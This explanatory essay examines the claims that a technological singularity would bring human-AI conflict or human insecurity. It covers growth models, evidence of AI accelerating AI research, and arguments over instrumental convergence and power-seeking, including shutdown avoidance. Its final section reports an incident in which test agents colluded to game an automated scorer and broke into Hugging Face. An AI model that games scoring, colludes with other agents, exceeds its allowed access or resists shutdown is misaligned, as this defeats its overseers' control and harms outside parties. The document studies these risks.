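# Human-AI conflict and human insecurity after a singularity: what has to be shown

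## What a singularity is and what claims are made about its consequences

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast, partly by improving itself, that past trends no longer help predict society's future. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a theory breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

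Many people who use the word "singularity" warn about its consequences. Some expect people and machines to fight. Others expect no fighting but still think most people will end up poor, powerless or unsafe. Each warning combines several claims, which is easy to do because writers use the word to mean quite different things.

### Three meanings of one word

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, ranging from accelerating change in general to the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Arguments about conflict and insecurity rely mostly on three of them.

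In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, though later writers usually date the paper to 1965) described an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's claim is that this feedback loop would cause the explosion, but it leaves open how long each cycle would take. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg's quotation of the passage omits this condition, although much of the later dispute about AI and conflict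 is about whether it holds. Good's paper nonetheless opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more concerned with the limits of what people can know about the future. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such experiments much faster still would take history to "a point where our models must be discarded".

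If Vinge's sense of the term means strictly that nothing after the singularity is predictable, a writer who adopts it cannot also predict a war or any other outcome. Vinge did not read it that strictly, since the same essay discusses human extinction, mass unemployment and the ways people now treat animals. A weaker reading is easier to defend. It holds that we can predict some outcomes without predicting the steps that lead to them, just as a poor chess player can foresee that a champion will win without foreseeing the champion's moves.

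Economists use the word for a pattern of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two such patterns. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite by some finite date. Some invented numbers make the difference plain:

- An economy that grows by 3% every year doubles about every 23 years for ever. This is exponential growth, and it is neither type, because the growth rate never changes.
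- An economy that grows by 3% this year, 4% next year, 5% the year after and so on without limit is on a Type I path.
- An economy that takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, then 2.5, each doubling taking half as long as the last, would fit infinitely many doublings into 40 years. That is Type II.

Sandberg reports that few writers, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and he quotes work that treats a mathematical singularity as a sign that a different regime will take over before the predicted date. Critics who dismiss the subject because infinity is physically impossible are therefore rejecting a claim that almost nobody makes. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek also list two milder alternatives to the two explosions, a fall in the growth rate and a single permanent rise like the one the Industrial Revolution brought. Which path is likely depends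 on growth models and on bottlenecks in production.

A singularity in one of the three senses need not be a singularity in the others. Aghion and colleagues show that automation alone could produce explosive growth, without self-improving AI. They also point out that if physical tasks remain essential to production, an explosion in machine intelligence might have only modest direct effects on the output of goods. They read Vinge as predicting a Type II event, but this is debatable, because he wrote of "an exponential runaway" and emphasised superhuman minds, saying little about output.

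Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained about the same confusion among a slightly different set of three ideas: accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that their modest versions support one another, while their strong versions tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's smooth trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who says the period is unpredictable, and Good, whose loop would make progress faster than the trend.

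People still confuse the different meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but in the same remarks he described "one crazy exponential" curve with no decisive tipping point. Exponential growth is not a singularity in the economists' sense, and it hardly fits Vinge's sense if people can still extrapolate the curve. Altman was probably speaking loosely, and he may have fairly described the start of Good's feedback loop. But anyone who concludes from his remarks that the future is now unknowable, or that war is near, is adding claims he did not make.

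Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past upheaval, from writing and printing to nuclear weapons and the internet, was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed each one. He also proposes tests of whether AI is different, three of which match the three senses fairly well. For Vinge's sense, the test is whether simple models still predict how well AI systems perform; for Good's, whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight; and for the economists', whether computing power, energy and data still hold progress back. A claim that "the singularity is here" is much easier to check once its author says which sense they mean.

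### AGI, superintelligence and misaligned AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can replace human labor across most of the economy. A system no smarter than a competent employee could qualify if it were competent at nearly everything and cheap enough to use.

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, roughly what Good earlier called an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of its thinking would add up to any human insight.

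The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because the predicted harms require different levels of capability. A collapse in wages would require only AGI. Defeating every human army seems to require superintelligence, or a very large number of AGI systems acting together.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers or the public did not intend, whether or not it is malicious. Suppose a hospital tells a system to raise the survival rate of its patients, and the system does so by turning the sickest people away. The system is misaligned because the hospital wanted healthier patients, even though it may look obedient on every report. A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be too weak to do much harm. A powerful system can also be dangerous while faithfully serving a tyrant. In that case the makers' intentions conflict with the public's, and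 it is clearer to describe this as a conflict between people than to attribute it to the AI.

### Who is in conflict with whom

"Conflict after a singularity" could mean at least three different fights, and the early literature already contains all of them.

The most familiar claim is that AI systems will come into conflict with people. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would come to rule the world, and he called for "war to the death" against them at once. Alan Turing (1951) said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

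Butler's letter is partly a joke, but it makes a real argument. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He even thought people might be better off than before. In the letter, only humans propose violence. But Butler conceded that machines might eventually develop the means to reproduce without human help, which could weaken their reason to treat people kindly.

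States may also fight each other, even if their AIs are perfectly obedient. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Two governments could go to war over who leads, or because one expects to be helpless if it waits.

The third fight is between the public and the people who build or own AI. Hugo de Garis describes an extreme version in *The Artilect War*. "Artilects" are his name for godlike machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times the human level. "Cosmists" want to build them, "Terrans" want to stop that, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves. He predicts that late in this century Cosmists and Terrans will fight a war that kills billions of people. Both sides in that war are human, and they fight over whether to build the machines. *The 21st.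 Century Artilect* (de Garis 1990), an essay he wrote in 1989, already expected such machines to raise the leading issue of world politics. A less extreme version of the fight concerns money. Makrehchi notes that a true singularity could concentrate wealth at unprecedented rates and so destabilise political institutions.

One conflict may well lead to another. A government that fears its rival may rush its AI project, and a rushed project may produce misaligned AI. Distinguishing the conflicts is still useful because their remedies differ. Better methods for giving AI systems the right goals would do little to ease an arms race, and a treaty between two great powers would not settle who owns the profits.

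### Four kinds of insecurity

People can be badly harmed without a war. Makrehchi's list of upheavals that institutions absorbed includes the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. So even if we know that a society's institutions survived a change, we know very little about how its people fared.

The second question concerns what development economists and diplomats call "human security". The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* introduced the term, which ties security to people instead of territories and to development instead of arms. The report named seven areas of threat: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. GDRC's *Human Security*, an online guide, summarises economic security as an assured basic income, employment and access to a safety net. KPU's *Human Security*, a university textbook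 chapter, reports that a UN commission's 2003 wording covers threats that are critical, meaning severe, and pervasive, meaning widespread. By that standard, the loss of most paid work in a country is a matter of human security, but a bad year for translators is not.

For the consequences of advanced AI, four kinds of loss carry most of the weight:

- **Income:** wages, and the benefits that replace them when work stops.
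- **Property:** homes, land, savings and shares, together with the laws that protect them. UNDP's list has no separate heading for this, but it becomes central if owning things is the only way left to earn.
- **Political say:** the power to make a government listen, whether through votes, strikes, taxes or the threat of revolt.
- **Physical safety:** freedom from violence, whoever or whatever commits it.

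A person can gain on one count while losing on another. A pensioner who holds shares in a chip maker might grow rich in the same decade that her vote stops mattering. A loss on one count also leads to losses on others, because someone with no income soon sells property, and someone with no political say cannot defend a pension. Vinge repeats a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler, writing about nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer need citizens, which would put all four at risk together.

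### What each warning has to establish

The claim that a singularity will cause conflict combines several predictions. Suppose an AI system running a group of data centres becomes superintelligent over a single winter, and its goal requires ever more electricity, which the city next door also needs. Four things have to be true before this leads to violent conflict.

1. *The transition is fast.* The system outgrows its operators before they notice what it is pursuing. Over twenty years they would have had many chances to correct or replace it.
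2. *Goals clash.* More power for the data centres means less for the city. If electricity were abundant, or if the system wanted only what its operators wanted, there would be nothing to fight about.
3. *No deal holds.* Firms and cities want the same electricity every day and settle the matter with a price. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so something has to spoil the bargain. Perhaps the city cannot trust a promise from a party that will be far stronger next year.
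4. *The AI side can do serious harm.* If the system controls no weapons and no vital equipment, and nobody will act on its behalf, the operators switch it off and the episode ends as a power cut.

The argument for conflict depends least on the first of the four claims, that change will be fast, because a slow change might also end in conflict. Speed matters mostly because it leaves people little time to fix the problems described in the other three. The argument is hard to make without those three, and a forecaster who finds each claim likely may still find it unlikely that all four are true. Writers often argue at length that human and AI goals will clash, and then write as though they had shown that war follows.

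The warning about insecurity needs a different chain. Take the same city and suppose that its AI is entirely obedient. An insurance company that employs 4,000 people to handle claims buys a system that does the work accurately, lawfully and exactly as instructed. For those employees to be lastingly poorer:

1. AI must do the work for less than it costs a person to live.
2. The employees must find no other job that pays as well, perhaps because AI can do those jobs too.
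3. They must own little of what gains value, such as AI companies, chips or land.
4. No tax, benefit or gift may make up the difference.

None of these steps depends on what the AI wants. Any of them could fail, since new kinds of work might appear, pension funds might hold the right shares, or the state might redistribute the gains. Whether the state would do so depends partly on whether it still needs these people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so their income is tied to their political influence. Obedient AI can also threaten physical safety, because a machine that always follows orders will follow those a human soldier might refuse.

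Speed matters here too, but it is measured against how quickly people and institutions adjust. Makrehchi's test is whether labor markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

Proof that AI systems reliably do as their owners say would refute the second step of the argument that a singularity leads to war between AI and people. It would not weaken the argument that a singularity leads to poverty, and might strengthen it, because companies are more willing to buy systems they can trust. A generous welfare state could protect the insurance workers from poverty, but it would not affect what a misaligned system tries to do with the city's electricity.

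## How fast the change would be, and why speed matters

Good's feedback loop does not determine whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. Most of the disagreement between people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect steady progress is about this question, which can be stated in one short equation.

### The feedback equation

dA/dt = g·A^φ

Here A is AI capability, on a scale where today's level is 1, and dA/dt is its speed of improvement. The constant g is the initial growth rate, so 0.2 means 20% a year. The exponent φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback, so when capability rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about φ%.

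- If φ is below 1, capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls.
- If φ equals 1, the growth rate stays at g for ever, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises along with capability, and A becomes infinite at time 1/((φ−1)g).

The last formula comes from solving the equation, which gives A = [1 − (φ−1)gt]^(−1/(φ−1)). When t reaches 1/((φ−1)g), the bracket falls to zero and A no longer has a finite value. With g = 0.2 a year, this happens after 1/(0.2 × 0.2) = 25 years if φ = 1.2, and after 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years if φ = 1.5.

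| φ | A after 5 years | A after 9 years | A after 20 years | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 55 | never |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 3,125 | year 25 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 100 | – | year 10 |

After five years, the exponential path and the φ = 1.2 path are still close together, at 2.7 and 3.1. Nobody can measure AI capability well enough to tell those apart with confidence. By year 20, the φ = 1.2 path is more than fifty times as high as the exponential one. We therefore can't tell from a few years of data, even good data, whether an explosion is coming.

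No real economy can reach infinity, because chips and electricity are finite and experiments take time. At some point φ must fall and the equation stops applying, but it is still useful for the period before that. On the φ = 1.5 path, capability quadruples in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, again in fifteen months, and again in under eight months. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could keep up at the start but would be far behind by the end, even if a physical limit stopped the process at a few hundred times today's level. The date at which A diverges is best read as a deadline, because if nothing has slowed the process by then, it will have outrun every institution that might respond.

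### What growth theory and history add

Economists have modeled the same loop for a whole economy. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines do all the research. Better ideas raise output, part of the output pays for more machines, and those machines find more ideas. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but the economy can add machines as fast as it can pay for them. Growth can explode even if ideas become steadily harder to find, provided the loop is strong enough to outweigh that difficulty.

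Spending patterns work against rapid growth. When machines make something very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive over two centuries and now accounts for a few percent of output in rich countries. Industries that improve slowly make up a growing share of the economy and hold back its growth.

William Nordhaus (2021) turned this dispute into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* If a singularity were near, he reasoned, buyers would be shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, and productivity and wages would be growing faster each decade. Capital would be earning a rising share of national income, and computers and software would be a rising share of all capital. Most of the tests came out negative. These last two shares were rising, but slowly, and he concluded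 that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. The tests remain useful because anyone can rerun them, although national accounts would probably be slow to show an explosion inside AI companies.

Robin Hanson, another economist, looked at a much longer period and argued that world growth has come in separate exponential modes, each far faster than the last. On his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up roughly 280-fold in the first transition and 60-fold in the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every three weeks to three months.

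That number comes from only two transitions, which can't establish a pattern, and the earlier one depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. Hanson's history undermines the claim that growth has always been about 3% a year and always will be, but it gives little reason to expect a third jump at any particular time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a similar attempt from the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

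### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The feedback loop runs through AI research, so the most direct evidence comes from the companies that do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put the horizon of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

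A falling doubling time does not by itself show that φ is above 1, because companies have also been adding more money, people and chips. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that training compute (the computing power used to build a model) has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025. They therefore ask whether progress would still accelerate if those outside inputs stopped growing.

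The choice of scale also affects how a trend looks. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, had risen fairly steadily by about 14 points a year since 2024. Plotted over time, the index follows a straight line, while METR's time horizon follows a steep exponential curve over much the same period.

Anthropic has tried to measure the automation of research more directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's September 2026 index, which rates work from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (AI alone). At level 4, called "leading", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none had reached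 level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Even a perfect index of this sort would not measure how fast research is going. Suppose AI did 26% of a fixed research process instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The process would take 74% of the old time, so it would run about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would run ten times as fast. By this relationship, known as Amdahl's law, most of the acceleration comes late, when people have few slow steps left to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

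### A first estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful attempt so far to estimate the strength of the loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration only if the product of three quantities is above 1:

1. *The return to research.* This is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
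2. *The effect of efficiency on capability.* A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
3. *The effect of capability on research.* This is the extra research effort that each additional index point brings, and almost nobody has measured it.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. The paper estimates the actual gain per point over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

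I would not lean hard on the gap.

The fourfold figure averages over sixteen points, and the latest points probably helped more than the early ones. If the whole gain had come from the last eight, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. But the survey answers could be far too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points to research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast. Even a doubling over sixteen points would be only 4% per point.

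Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers a higher figure from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging. It was eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024, which he takes to mean that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree. He and Anthropic could both be right, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

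The loop could also start and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do well at improving prompts, because each trial takes little computing power, and worse at the main training stage, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot.

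GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, argues that if AI research were fully automated, years of progress might take months or less. It notes that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They call their evidence preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists obstacles that Hinton and his co-authors concede could prevent an explosion: limited hardware, work that resists automation, and diminishing returns to research. Hardware seems the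 most serious, since a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them.

On the present evidence, AI is speeding up AI research, and the effect is growing, but nobody has shown that φ is above 1 or that it will stay below 1. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call their own calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

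### From capability to society

Even if the acceleration comes, society need not change at the same speed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a new method has to be turned into a product, people have to adopt it, and they have to reorganise their work around it. Each stage can only go so fast. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around small motors on individual machines and retrained their workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, regulators and insurers slow adoption further, often for good reasons.

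Survey evidence from businesses is consistent with this so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The paper also distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, such as writing code and optimising algorithms, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. Computers can check the results of narrow work quickly and easily, so an explosion might stay largely confined to that work for some time.

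AI could bring change faster than electricity did, because it reaches its users over phones and computers they already own and may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months. But Anthropic is close to the easiest case, because it is a software company whose staff build the tool, want to use it and don't need an outside regulator's permission to change how they work. Hospitals and tax offices will take longer.

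Fast capability growth does not by itself imply fast social change, and inferring one from the other is the most common error in this subject. For example, the doubling of METR's time horizon every few months does not show that half of all office jobs will be gone in three years. Job losses also depend on whether the systems are reliable enough to sell (a 50% success rate is not enough), whether firms buy them, whether the law allows their use, and whether the firms that buy them then dismiss anyone.

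Slow diffusion protects people mainly from harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment. Even if most offices had changed little, a misaligned system could do damage from inside the company that built it, and a government could use a handful of systems for cyberattacks.

### Why the same change does more harm when it is fast

In an occupation with 400,000 workers and 40-year careers, about 10,000 people retire each year. If AI takes over the work evenly across 40 years, employers can stop hiring and nobody loses a job. If it takes over in four years, 40,000 workers retire and employers dismiss the other 360,000. Colleges that can retrain 20,000 people a year would need 18 years to retrain them all. The technology and the total number of jobs eliminated are the same in both cases.

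Laws can also lag behind AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. METR's horizon would double about six times in a period that long, even at its slower long-run rate. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. Treaties can take longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

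Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a century of technological progress in a few years would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, with little time to learn from any of them. Engineers would also have less time to find out that a system was misaligned before its successor replaced it. A small lead would matter more, too. Two companies six months apart have nearly the same products when progress is slow, but if those six months contain several years' worth of progress, the leader may have capabilities the other cannot match. A rival state that foresees such a gap has a motive for preventive war.

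A faster change is not always worse for the people affected, because governments sometimes respond better to a sudden shock than to a slow decline. In spring 2020 several European states began paying the wages of millions of idle workers within weeks, while many towns that lost their factories over twenty years got very little. A sudden collapse in employment might prompt a more generous response than a gradual collapse would, provided the government still had the money and the motive to act.

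## Whether AI systems would have goals opposed to people's

Rapid progress would leave people little time to correct an AI system whose goals clash with theirs, but it gives no reason to expect a clash. That needs its own argument, which has to establish four things:

- The systems pursue goals over long periods, instead of finishing a task and stopping.
- Those goals differ from what people want.
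- Pursuing them takes things that people need, such as electricity, land or the ability to switch the systems off.
- Many copies or systems can act together, unless one of them is strong enough to act alone.

Showing that AI systems' goals would differ from people's is not enough to show that the goals would conflict. A system built to prove theorems, for example, might need only an old server to pursue its goal.

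### How a system could learn the wrong goal

Companies have a strong commercial motive to build systems with goals. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that the leading AI companies want to automate most economically valuable work, and he expects this will require systems that plan. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions whether software that plays chess or manages money would need desires, though he grants them for the sake of argument. By 2026 companies were running agents that worked on one assignment for days, so current systems already pursue goals, at least for the length of an assignment.

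Developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behavior, and the system learns something that produces that behavior. They do not write its goals into the code. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two ways this goes wrong. In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matched the reward only by coincidence. An agent that had to open chests with keys learned to collect keys as a goal in itself, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests.

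Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will be large enough to threaten humanity. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous system would have to value something so highly that it was willing to permanently disempower people for it. He thinks this is unlikely in language models, which understand morality and instructions far better than the simple agents above. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people want, but it is weak evidence of how a system behaves when it is struggling to finish a real task.

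### Instrumental convergence

Some of a system's behavior might be predictable even if its final goal is not. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to seek resources, power and its own survival. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom combines it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have any goal, however strange. Suppose a system's goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible:

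1. If its operators switch it off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to stay on.
2. If they change its goal, it will stop working on π, so it has a reason to keep its goal.
3. More computers and better algorithms would produce more digits, so it has a reason to acquire resources and improve itself.
4. People can switch it off, and they use electricity and materials that it could use, so it has a reason to get them out of the way.

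None of these steps depends on π or requires any hatred of people. The goal could just as well be to make paperclips or raise a shipping company's profits.

But the steps show only what would help the system, and agents do not pursue everything that would help them. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him get much of what he wants, yet he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control, not just that they would find power useful or seek some of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they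 care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

One reply is that the costs that deter people would be trivial for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so claiming that the costs would be low assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

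Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used mathematics to test whether the tendency is real or whether people merely project their own ambitions onto machines. In their model, an agent moves among possible states of the world, and each state carries a reward. The power of a state is the agent's average ability to collect future reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

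Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V* is the total reward, now and later, that a perfect agent could collect from s. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

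Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A system that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. A system that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. A system that can choose among nine states has power 9/10.

The main result also holds for rewards that are not spread evenly. For example, an agent might care only about whether it ends up off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Being off is best in two of them, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With 99 rooms, being off would be best in 1% of cases. Any other set of different numbers gives the same proportions. In this sense, under most reward functions, an agent does better by keeping its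 options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that pursue their reward perfectly, and left its extension to trained systems for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The prediction still covers trained systems only insofar as they optimize their training reward, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states. The agent that hoarded keys, for example, had learned to pursue something other than its training reward.

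The proof also doesn't show that an agent that avoids shutdown would harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care strongly about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that "power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

His most damaging objection is about how states are counted. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either engineers then have an easy cure for power-seeking, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally.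 In the second case, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states available to it.

### Random goals and trained goals

Gallow also assumes random goals but, unlike Turner, finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, because his agent can care about more things. An agent in Turner's model cares only about which states it visits, while Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, can also care about how it gets there. Sia might prefer calculating π without interruption to stopping work to seize a power station. If nothing is known about Sia's desires, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different consequences.

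Gallow does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later, but they are not necessarily strong. In one illustration with three options, Sia takes the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29% of the time. Thorstad adds, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

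Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent must protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this. A critic replies in a comment on the paper that people will probably build systems with self-preserving preferences anyway, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. If so, the danger would remain even if the paper is right about rationality.

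The same reply applies to much of the criticism, since nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Companies train systems to do difficult jobs, and almost all of these are easier with more time, computing power and access to other systems. Training could therefore produce a habit of acquiring these resources, even if reasoning alone would not. It could also produce systems that respect limits, as Thorstad expects. The outcome depends on how companies train their systems, and observing the systems at work is a better way to find out than proving theorems about random goals.

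### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

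OpenAI was testing hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. About 1,200 agents found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

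METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Helping other agents was a motive for 21. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had already found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

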